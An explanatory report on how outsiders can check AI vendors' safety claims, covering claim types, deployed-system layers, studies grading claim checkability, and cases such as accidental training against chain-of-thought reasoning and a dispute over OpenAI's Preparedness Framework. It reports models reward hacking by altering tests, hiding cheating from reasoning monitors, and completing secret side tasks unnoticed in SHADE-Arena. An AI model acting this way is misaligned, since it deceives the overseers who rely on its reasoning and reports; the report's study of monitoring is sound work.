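# How outsiders can check vendors' safety claims about AI systems against what ships

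## What a safety claim says and what an AI product is made of

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) products publish claims about how safe those products are. A vendor may write that its chatbot refuses requests for help with weapons, that a filter catches most attempts at abuse, or that outside experts spent weeks attacking the product before its release. Customers choose products partly because of these claims, and regulators use them as evidence, yet few of them can look inside the company. How far an outsider can check a claim depends on exactly what the vendor claims and which part of the product the claim is about.

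A safety claim is a vendor's statement that its AI product has a safeguard, that the safeguard works to some degree, that the vendor followed a safety process, or that a danger is absent. A safeguard is a technical measure or process meant to keep the AI system from causing harm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from safety engineering, in which a claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. (Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which use explicit arguments to tie such claims to evidence. Some AI companies now do something similar.) A vendor can be imprecise about either the property or the object.

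### Four kinds of claim

The simplest claim is that a safeguard exists. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, lists "input and output filters" among its safeguards (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). These filters are programs, separate from the model, that check what users send and what the model answers, in xAI's case for help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. To check the claim, someone has to find evidence of the filter in source code, a configuration file, or a distinctive error returned for a blocked request. A refusal in the chat window is not enough, because the model itself may have learned in training to decline such requests. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026), which turns vendors' published claims into tests, therefore classes a claim about one component in isolation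 as untestable by prompts.

Other claims include a figure for how a safeguard behaves. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that the model's safeguards trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. Customers cannot check that figure because it is an average over all users' sessions, and only Anthropic has the logs. The figure also doesn't measure how well the safeguards work, since a filter could trigger in 5% of sessions and still miss most of the dangerous ones.

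A claim such as "the filter blocks 99% of requests for malicious software" is easier to check, because an outsider can test a sample. Suppose a tester sends 300 such requests and nine get through. If the filter really missed only 1%, about three should get through, and nine or more would do so by chance in fewer than one in 200 such tests. The result is evidence against the vendor's claim, provided the 300 requests resemble the ones behind the 99% figure. But the vendor can always answer that the outsider's requests were harder or more unusual than its own, and no outsider can settle the argument without the vendor's test set.

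Other claims are about the company's own conduct. "Independent experts tested the model for two weeks before release" describes past events, which the finished product's output can't confirm. The evidence has to come from contracts, dated test logs and the experts' own account. Even proof that the testing took place wouldn't show whether it did any good. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an analysis by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, which covered 20 organisations that report on their AI risk management under an international scheme. Few of them disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether the controls on paper matched real-world outcomes.

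The hardest claim to check is that a danger is absent, for instance that a model cannot guide a novice through making a nerve agent. One successful attempt refutes the claim, but failed attempts can only put a limit on the likely success rate. If a tester makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1% (as a rule of thumb, three divided by the number of attempts). This holds only for attempts of the same sort, and a more skilled tester might succeed on the next one. Moshood and colleagues therefore record a claim that survived all their prompts as "no counterexample observed" rather than as verified. A stronger check would use a copy of the model without its trained refusals, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. This requires inside access, meaning access to non-public material. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage,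 Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that independent auditors should have it.

Real documents often mix these kinds of claim in one sentence. "Our filters, which outside experts tested, stop 99% of malware requests" asserts that the filters exist, that outside experts tested them and that they stop 99% of malware requests. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, so a checker has to separate them before testing any.

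### The layers of a deployed system

A safety claim also has an object, which may be a model or a whole system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed definitions in academic papers, standards and laws, and found that most of them blurred the boundary between the two terms. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture (the layout of the calculation), and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. For a user, the deployed system is everything that shapes what they get.

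One request can show how much those other components matter. Suppose a vendor sells an assistant called Helper and says it does not help people break into computer systems without permission. A user writes, "Here is my clinic's login page. Find a way in without a password." The user may be the clinic's technician checking for security flaws, or a thief trying to steal patient records. On launch day, Helper asks for proof of permission and offers general advice on securing the page.

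Helper's central component is its weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine which text the model produces for a given input. The model also learns to decline requests during training. If the vendor later trains Helper to be a better programmer and swaps in the new weights, the new model may write the attack instead of declining.

Besides the weights, the product includes a system prompt, which gives the vendor's standing instructions in ordinary sentences. The model receives it before the user's message. xAI, for example, says it uses its system prompt to tell its models not to deceive the user. If Helper's caution about the clinic depends on a line such as "assist with security testing only where the user shows permission", an employee can remove the caution by deleting that line, without retraining the model.

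Filters check what goes into the model and what comes out. Many are classifiers, small models that score a message for likely misuse and block it if the score is above a threshold. If the clinic request scores 0.6, the filter blocks it at a threshold of 0.5 and lets it through at 0.7. Vendors have ordinary commercial reasons to change these thresholds. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that it was working to reduce these false alarms.

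Routing determines which model answers a request. Fable 5 passed queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) listed these as certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers). Anthropic offered the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. So two customers could send the clinic request to products built on the same weights and receive answers from different models. For Helper, a new routing rule could send the request to a stronger model with no visible sign of the switch.

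Tools and permissions determine what the system can do besides produce text. Without tools, Helper can at most describe the attack, but with a web browser and a command line it can try the attack on the clinic's server. This layer also includes who approves each step. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), which lists changes to its services for programmers, records a new setting in October 2026 that lets a model, instead of a person, approve or deny some of an agent's requests to use tools.

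The outermost layer is the interface. Most people use a chat window. Businesses usually connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), where they can write their own system prompt and the vendor's instructions for the chat product may not apply. Safeguards can also differ between interfaces. OpenAI's monitoring of its GPT-6 Astra model for signs of misaligned behaviour covers supported requests sent through one particular API, so a claim about that monitoring may not hold for requests sent another way.

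A system that works on its own for hours has more parts than this list includes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) adds memory, logging, monitors, escalation paths and the people who oversee the work. The safety case under review was Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims while evading oversight. The review objected that the argument dealt largely with the base model and a layer of human oversight, while the claim was about what the whole deployed system could do.

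### Documents and version names

Vendors make many of their safety claims in a few standard documents. A model card describes a model's intended uses, limits and test results. A system card covers the system built on the model, including safeguards outside the weights. Vendors use the two terms loosely, and a single document can cover several products. Anthropic published one system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it described as two configurations of one model, so readers have to work out which configuration each statement is about. In a safety framework, a company publishes rules for which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of risk. The company commits to these rules in advance, then reports in a card what it did for a particular release.

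An outsider needs to know the model version to match a card to a product. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model that programmers can call by its own identifier. An alias is a product name that the vendor can point to different snapshots over time. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" follows the model currently in ChatGPT, and OpenAI moved it to newer snapshots in June, August and October 2026.

A model's name does not show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot. Anthropic keeps a snapshot's weights fixed, but the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rule for picking each next word) can change.

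### How a claim fails

A safety claim may never have been true, for example if the vendor announced a filter that nobody had switched on. It may also be true only of a different version, as when the vendor tested one snapshot and shipped another, or tested the chat product while the buyer uses the API. The vendor can then describe the test accurately, but the buyer can't rely on the results for the product they use.

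A claim may also have been true when it was made but no longer be true, because someone raised the filter's threshold or pointed the alias at new weights without updating the safety page. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls such a change a silent update if the vendor does not disclose it with a version and a date. The company making the claim may not know about the change. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications run on another company's model, which its owner can change outside the application maker's control. Disclosed changes can also make old test results out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how two GPT-6 models handled images and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

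Finally, a claim may be too vague to test. The review of safety frameworks noted that xAI mentions safety training without further detail, so a tester has little to look for. Moshood and colleagues discuss a vendor's statement that its models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts". A tester can send such requests, but a model that complies is behaving as the vendor described, and "occasionally" doesn't specify how much compliance would make the statement false.

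Outsiders can easily confuse these failures. If a tester finds today that Helper writes the attack on the clinic, the claim is false of Helper today. But the vendor may have misdescribed the product from the start, tested a different version, or changed a setting last week. The tester needs dated evidence about particular versions to tell which happened, and the answer affects both blame and the remedy.

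### Who the outsiders are

By default, any outsider can read the published documents and use the product, but the vendor normally keeps the filter settings, routing rules and internal test logs private.

Buyers see somewhat more than the public, because they have a contract and records of their own use. OpenAI, for example, gives API customers a dashboard of blocked requests, sorted by the end users the customer has identified. The dashboard covers only the customer's own traffic. A large buyer can ask for more documents before it signs, when the vendor has the most reason to supply them.

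Researchers mostly use black-box tests, which rely only on what any customer can send to the product and receive from it. They compensate for this limited access by running many tests systematically, and where a vendor publishes its weights or code, they can study those directly. Journalists can use the same product, and can also draw on what current and former employees tell them or hand over.

A regulator starts with public documents and any reports vendors must file by law. Whether it can demand more depends on the powers a legislature has given it. A court ordinarily sees nothing until somebody brings a case, but it can then order a company to produce internal records and its staff to testify under oath. This may reveal the filter settings and test logs that other outsiders never see.

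## How many claims in vendors' documents can be checked

Most outside checking starts with a vendor's system cards and safety pages. A reader can first ask whether these documents give enough information to check a claim, and then whether the claim is true. Two studies collected claims from published documents and graded each one to measure how many can be checked.

### Two counts of checkable claims

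Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examines whether a reader could validate AI developers' claims using only the information that came with them. It grades 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers on a six-field rubric for reproducibility. About 13 of the claims (21%) were directly verifiable. The most common problems were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test, and no access to something the test depended on.

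Claims that outsiders can't check are easy to find in recent documents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards", but "strong" could mean almost any success rate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra says that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, some of them drawn from real use of its products. Only OpenAI has those requests, so nobody else can repeat the comparison.

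Chaudhury calls the study a proof of concept, and it is small. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the true share of verifiable claims could range from about 13% to 33%. The uncertainty is probably larger, because a developer that leaves the prompts out of one test description is likely to leave them out of the next. The result also depends on which sentences Chaudhury counted as claims.

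In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded a larger sample of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale based on OECD policy. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many developers' models through the same benchmarks. Overall, 38.1% were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated and the rest fell in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

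Mahule also gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall figure, found by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the result on many random resamples of the same claims. The range reflects chance in which claims were sampled, but not how a second reader might grade them or how the documents were chosen. The choice of documents matters because HELM's reports come from outside evaluators and Hugging Face mostly hosts models that anyone can download. A buyer of ChatGPT or Claude can therefore learn little from the 38.1% about OpenAI's or Anthropic's documents.

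Averaging the two headline figures wouldn't show that about 30% of claims are checkable, because the studies used different documents and measured different things. For example, a model card might state that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts and link to a table of results. The table gives the claim some support, but a reader can't rerun the test without the prompts and the grading rules. Chaudhury's standard is probably stricter, and would give a lower figure even on the same documents. Pooling all 473 claims wouldn't help either, because Mahule had nearly seven times as many claims and the result, 36%, would mostly reflect Mahule's figure.

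Neither study counted how many claims are true. A claim can be accurate even if it has no support, and being checkable doesn't make it true.

### Why safety claims do badly

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. For a standard image-recognition benchmark, researchers usually publish the code, the weights and a fixed test set. For a conclusion that a model poses little risk to society, readers get almost no method they can trace. This is a position paper, and its ranking is based on judgement rather than a count, but Mahule's result for safety claims is consistent with it.

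The paper lists what a reader would need to check some typical claims, and what is usually missing:

| Example of a claim | What a reader needs | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on a named benchmark | The prompts, grading procedure, scoring rules and model version | The prompts and the instructions to graders |
| Safety training cut toxic outputs by 80% | The model before that training, the training set-up and the test code | The test code and the reward model (which scores answers during training) |
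| An external team found no increase in weapons risk above the threshold | The test procedure, the scope of the tests, and the threshold with its rationale | The procedure and the reasons for the threshold |
| The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope, method and scoring criteria, and the testers' qualifications | A clear method and any independent access |

Vendors have a good reason to withhold some of the material in the last column. Prompts that defeat a model's safeguards are useful to attackers, as are detailed tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen. But the column also includes things a vendor could usually explain without helping anyone build a weapon, such as why it chose a threshold or how graders decided what counted as a refusal.

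### Scores for whole companies

Other researchers grade companies instead of individual claims. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The researchers asked the companies to report on their own practices, and gathered the information themselves for six of them, including Anthropic and xAI. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

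Only some of the 100 questions help anyone check a safety claim. One is whether the company measures and publishes the effect of its safety training, and another is whether it releases the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat the measurement. Others are about water use or data workers' pay, so a company could raise its score a lot without making its safety claims easier to check.

On questions that bear on safety, Wan and colleagues found that companies publish many test results but often too little detail to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Overlap matters because a model that saw the test prompts in training may have learned to refuse those prompts while still answering similar ones.

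The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. This drop may overstate how much more secretive companies became, because the researchers changed the questions between the two editions and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, set a higher bar for several of them. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but withheld them in 2025. Effort also affects the scores, since companies that prepared their own reports did considerably better.

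A low score can also mislead readers about what a company has published. Stanford HAI's summary of the index, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, says that xAI shares no information about its models' risks or the steps it takes to reduce them. Yet xAI's safety framework lists input and output filters. Such statements may have been too general to earn a point in the index, which is different from xAI having published none.

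*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, rates 12 safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives a quotation and reasoning for every grade. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores aren't only due to comparing a young industry with nuclear power.

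Claims are often hard to check because they are vague. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

The ratings involve a lot of judgement, for instance whether a framework addresses a criterion "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%). They also measure whether a commitment is present, so a company can earn marks for a danger threshold set far too high. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third. Another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave them 20% and 21%. SaferAI's researchers attribute such differences to their own narrower focus on what the frameworks promise.

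Framework ratings also go out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version that SaferAI had rated. In July, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on another outside review, which found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. SaferAI's researchers had already seen some commitments weaken between versions. They point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a change log and reasons for each change.

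### Proposed reporting standards

Several groups have proposed standard formats that would make gaps in a report easier to see. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) is the most detailed. It gives a 28-item checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it to write reports, and outsiders can use it to grade them. With a checklist, even a non-expert can notice when a report leaves something out.

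A follow-up study, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. All three came out before the standard, so any gaps show how developers reported at the time, not whether they would follow it. The first version of STREAM covers only tests of dangerous abilities in chemistry and biology, so a vendor could meet all 28 criteria and still publish nothing useful about how often its filters fail.

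*Audit Cards* (2025) argues that a test's results depend on non-technical details, such as conflicts of interest, as well as on the technical method. If a system card states that outside experts found no serious problems, an audit card could add who chose the experts, who paid them and what they could access. Readers could then judge how much weight to give the experts' verdict, even if they couldn't repeat the test.

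*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes attaching four signals to each published score to show whether someone else could rerun the test, whether the documentation is complete, who reported the result, and whether the result is comparable with others. The cards give no grades and set no pass mark. They would help a buyer comparing two vendors' refusal rates see whether the vendors had used different tests.

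None of these formats settles what to do about material too dangerous to publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, require authors to publish the material behind their safety claims by default. If publication would be dangerous, confidential reviewers would examine the material instead. If confidential review isn't feasible either, authors could still report the claim as context, but couldn't use it to argue that a model is safe to release. The rule would apply only to papers submitted to the conference, so vendors could still make the same claims in their system cards.

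### Rewriting a real claim

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the model's safeguards as "designed to block the same dual-use, potentially risky exchanges as Fable 5". Dual-use requests, like the clinic login request, could serve defence or attack. The card lists an exception for some searches for vulnerabilities in source code.

This is useful to customers who are upgrading from Fable 5, but it is hard to prove false. "Designed to" describes an intention, and Anthropic could have that intention even if the safeguards often failed. "The same" exchanges could be a list of requests, a set of topics or a general policy. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. A version of the sentence that answers these questions might read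 as follows, with invented numbers:

> The attached file contains 500 cybersecurity requests that Fable 5 blocked. Fable 5.1's safeguards block at least 490 of them when a customer sends each request once through the API, without a system prompt, to the snapshot named below. A request counts as blocked if the customer receives a block notice and no answer from Fable 5.1. The file contains no requests to find vulnerabilities in source code.

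Any customer with API access could run this test. If the safeguards blocked only 430 requests, the claim would be false for the product as it was that day. The customer wouldn't need access to Fable 5, which Anthropic may eventually retire.

The rewritten sentence covers only 500 requests rather than every risky exchange, and those requests may not resemble what a real attacker would send. A vendor could also tune its filter to block the published list and little else. To guard against this, an independent tester could run the filter on a second, private list of similar requests and publish only the result.

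### What reading the documents can establish

A careful reader can find missing support, vague wording and contradictions without using the product. A release can contradict an earlier promise. For example, SaferAI's researchers point out that xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Some contradictions are only mistakes, and vendors do fix their cards. Anthropic corrected the model's name on several figures in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publishing it.

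Close reading can also show that a result has another explanation. When OpenAI tests a model for dangerous biological knowledge, it counts refusals as successes so that they don't make the model look less capable than it is. In *GPT-6 Astra*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, argues that the few large increases in Astra's scores are probably artefacts of this method. Suppose one model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 10, for a score of 50. If the next model also answers 40 correctly but refuses 30, it scores 70 without knowing any more biology. A reader would need the number of refusals on each test to check his explanation.

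Documents alone can't show whether a vendor does what it has written. SaferAI's researchers warn that their own scores could be wrong in either direction, because a company may have strong practices that it barely documents, or may publish detailed commitments and ignore them. The same problem affects *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept promises made in 2023. The average was 52% overall but only 17% for protecting model weights from theft, and 11 companies scored zero on that promise. Some of the 11 may have had good security but kept the details from potential thieves, so a zero doesn't show that a company's security was poor.

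## Cases in which a vendor's account of its safeguards was corrected or disputed

A vendor can write a clear, complete document that still misdescribes what the company did. Outsiders usually learn of this when the vendor publishes a correction or when a critic finds that two of the vendor's documents don't match. Most of the cases here come from Anthropic's corrections of its own documents, and the main dispute is about OpenAI.

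### Training on a model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, which developers call the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. This can help with safety because a model that is going to cheat on a task sometimes writes down its plan, where a person or a monitoring program can read it.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less useful for detecting cheating. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, software called reward code scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a model has to repair a program and writes, "I can't find the bug, so I'll change the test to make it pass." If the reward code scores only the finished program, training does nothing to discourage the model from writing down such plans. If the reward code also penalises such plans in the reasoning, the model can score higher either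 by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. In the second case, the cheating continues, but a monitor that reads the reasoning no longer has evidence of it.

Keeping the reasoning away from the reward code is therefore a safeguard, although it blocks nothing by itself and has limits even when it works. Anthropic wrote in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, that it has little confidence in any leading model to give a complete account of its reasoning. The company made the weaker claim that the model probably has to write down its thoughts when a task takes many steps, so it should be worse at doing such tasks secretly than openly.

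In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that it had "continued our practice" of not training on the chain of thought. Four months later, in the report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

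Exposing a model's reasoning is harmless when the reward code ignores it, as code that only checks whether a spreadsheet adds up would. In some cases, however, the reasoning also reached preference models, which rate responses and might well mark down an openly stated plan to cheat. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. One cause for some concern was its result on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a secret side task without being noticed. In runs with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, up from about 0% for previous models. The error may have contributed to the increase, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors.

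The December statement may still be accurate, since Anthropic has not named Opus 4.5 as one of the affected models. But the practice failed in the models that followed, and Opus 4.6 had already had a separate, smaller error, which Anthropic reported in that model's system card. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critical post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, puts the earlier error at less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training.

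The Claude Opus 4 case arose from a misunderstanding rather than a bug. Anthropic (2025) wrote a pilot report on the risk that the model would sabotage people's work, and asked METR, which evaluates AI models, to review it. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received redacted and unredacted drafts and put follow-up questions to Anthropic in writing and in interviews with employees. The questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. Redwood Research concludes that Anthropic had exposed Opus 4's reasoning because it hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid doing so. If that is right, the practice that Anthropic "continued" in December 2025 can't have gone back as far as Opus 4, which came out earlier that year.

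Anthropic gave fuller figures in its Risk Report of August 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes. The last column of this table is calculated from those figures and is relevant to how easily Anthropic could have caught the problem.

| Model | Share of training episodes with exposed reasoning | Chance that 100 random episodes include an exposed one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
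| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |

Mowshowitz says that the problem was worse than people had thought, and that the figures are lower bounds. It certainly affected more models than people had thought, since the list includes models that Anthropic released after disclosing the error in April. But the figure for Mythos Preview fell from about 8% to 5.1%. The two figures may count different things, because the August one covers only episodes that Anthropic trained on.

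Anthropic also became more pessimistic about the consequences. By Mowshowitz's account, it now believes the exposure substantially damaged its own and outsiders' ability to monitor Mythos Preview's reasoning, though it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. It admitted that it had found more sources of exposure after believing it had removed almost all of them. According to a news report carried by Webull, new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

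Redwood's main criticism is that Anthropic could have caught the error with little effort by checking the exact input to the reward code in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes were exposed, the chance that all 100 would be clean is about 1 in 4,000 (0.92^100). Redwood also thought a few hours' work should have been enough to find the error when it first appeared, in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The August figures, which came out after Redwood wrote this, weaken the point for Opus 4.6. At an exposure rate of 0.2%, a sample of 100 would miss the error about four times in five, and a 95% chance of finding it would require around 1,500 episodes.

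Because the error was confined to a few kinds of task, a checker who looked at one episode of every kind would have had a much better chance of finding it than one who sampled at random. Redwood also suggests an automatic test, in which a program changes only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the score changes. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up, though it describes its account of what happened inside Anthropic as speculation.

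Redwood doesn't treat the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work. It points out that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning in its risk report, so keeping the reasoning readable was not a top priority, and it thanks the company for disclosing the problem. One author guesses that these accidents are not the main reason why Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. He suspects that Claude doesn't separate its reasoning sharply from its answers, so ordinary training on the answers changes the reasoning too.

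No customer could have discovered any of this by using the product, because reward code stays inside the company and users see at most a summary of the model's reasoning. A careful reader of the Opus 4.6 system card could have learned that the safeguard had failed once and asked whether Anthropic had searched for other failures. METR got further with Opus 4 because Anthropic had agreed to answer its questions.

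### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required. If true, this would also have broken SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Fortune).

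The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about when the safeguards become compulsory. As Nolan describes the framework, a model with high cybersecurity risk needs special safeguards against its own misbehavior, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI added a second condition in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, requiring the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The Midas Project interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards for high risk alone. Under OpenAI's interpretation, they weren't required because it had concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

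OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the statement in the release report was meant to clarify its intent. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that he had read the documents and saw no ambiguity. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

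The Midas Project has the stronger argument about timing. A rule gives outsiders little assurance if the company that wrote it can decide what it means on the day it would apply. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described the law as letting companies pick their own safety plan and change it as needed, provided they are honest about it and follow it. OpenAI could easily have published a dated amendment a week earlier, which would have removed most of the dispute. But the poor timing doesn't show that OpenAI invented the second condition so it could release the model. The company may have intended that condition all along and drafted the framework badly.

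OpenAI and The Midas Project also disagreed about whether GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI said the model had not demonstrated it on proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that an older, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That casts some doubt on OpenAI's conclusion, but a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of OpenAI's threshold. Because that threshold was not published, neither side could show that the other was wrong.

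The California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not comment on any investigation or say whether one existed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the office is investigating, has investigated and found nothing, or never investigated.

The accusation required no inside access, because anyone could read the framework, Altman's statement about the risk category and the release report on the day the model came out. Before that day, an outsider could at most have noticed the unclear wording and asked OpenAI what it meant. Readers also had to check the reporting for changes, since Fortune revised its article on the day of publication, moving OpenAI's denial higher and changing the headline to make clear that the company disputed the accusation.

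### Corrections to system cards

Anthropic puts a changelog at the front of its system cards. Most entries fix typos, but some change what a safety claim means or which model it covers.

Anthropic corrected the system card for Mythos Preview one day after publishing it in April 2026. It removed a quotation from Opus 4.6 that it had attributed to Mythos Preview. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model's welfare, to match the latest version of the group's report. An outsider could have caught the mistake about Eleos's findings by comparing the card with the report, but only someone with Anthropic's records could have caught the misattributed quotation.

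Three days after publication, Anthropic made more important changes to its *Alignment Risk Update* for the same model. One was about a test of the monitoring used to detect reward hacking during training. (Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend, such as altering a test so that it passes.) Anthropic originally wrote that it had run the monitoring on a "diverse set" of realistic reward hacks, and that the monitoring had detected about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue. It corrected this to say that it had tested only "a key component" of the monitoring, and it removed the word "diverse".

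The correction changed neither the 90% figure nor Anthropic's conclusion that its monitoring as a whole gives strong though imperfect visibility into reward hacking. But it weakened the support for that conclusion, because a component can work well in a test while another part of the system loses the alert or never sends the component the right data. Anthropic notes in the changelog that the test covered one component, but doesn't explain what this means for the conclusion.

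The same changelog describes another edit as a clarification of which risks certain paragraphs were about. The original introduction stated that Anthropic would have to speed up its risk reduction work to keep risks low, and that it had "an achievable path to doing so". The corrected text claims an achievable path only to "significant improvement", and only for the kinds of failure the company had identified in Mythos Preview. This is a much smaller claim, but readers can see the difference only by comparing the two versions, which both have the date April 7, 2026 on the cover.

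An outside review can cover a different version of a safety report from the public one. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, one dated February 11 and another that it received on March 3. When METR published its reviews, it still expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version, so readers could not yet read that version themselves.

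The most substantial entry in the changelog for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 records a change to the product as well as to the card. Fable 5 came with safeguards against helping people build advanced language models, for instance by setting up the data pipelines and computer clusters used in training. Anthropic said it added them because it didn't want to speed up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. The company also has a commercial interest in these restrictions, which it calls "competitive use safeguards" in a heading in the card.

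Two days after the launch, Anthropic replaced the first version of these safeguards with one that hands the request to a Claude Opus model, and rewrote the card to match. The changelog entry gives some clues about how the first version worked but doesn't describe it. Anthropic deleted a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguards, and removed a word to show that the safeguards no longer differed in nature from Fable 5's others. It kept some discussion of the first version in the section on model welfare, where it had raised concerns.

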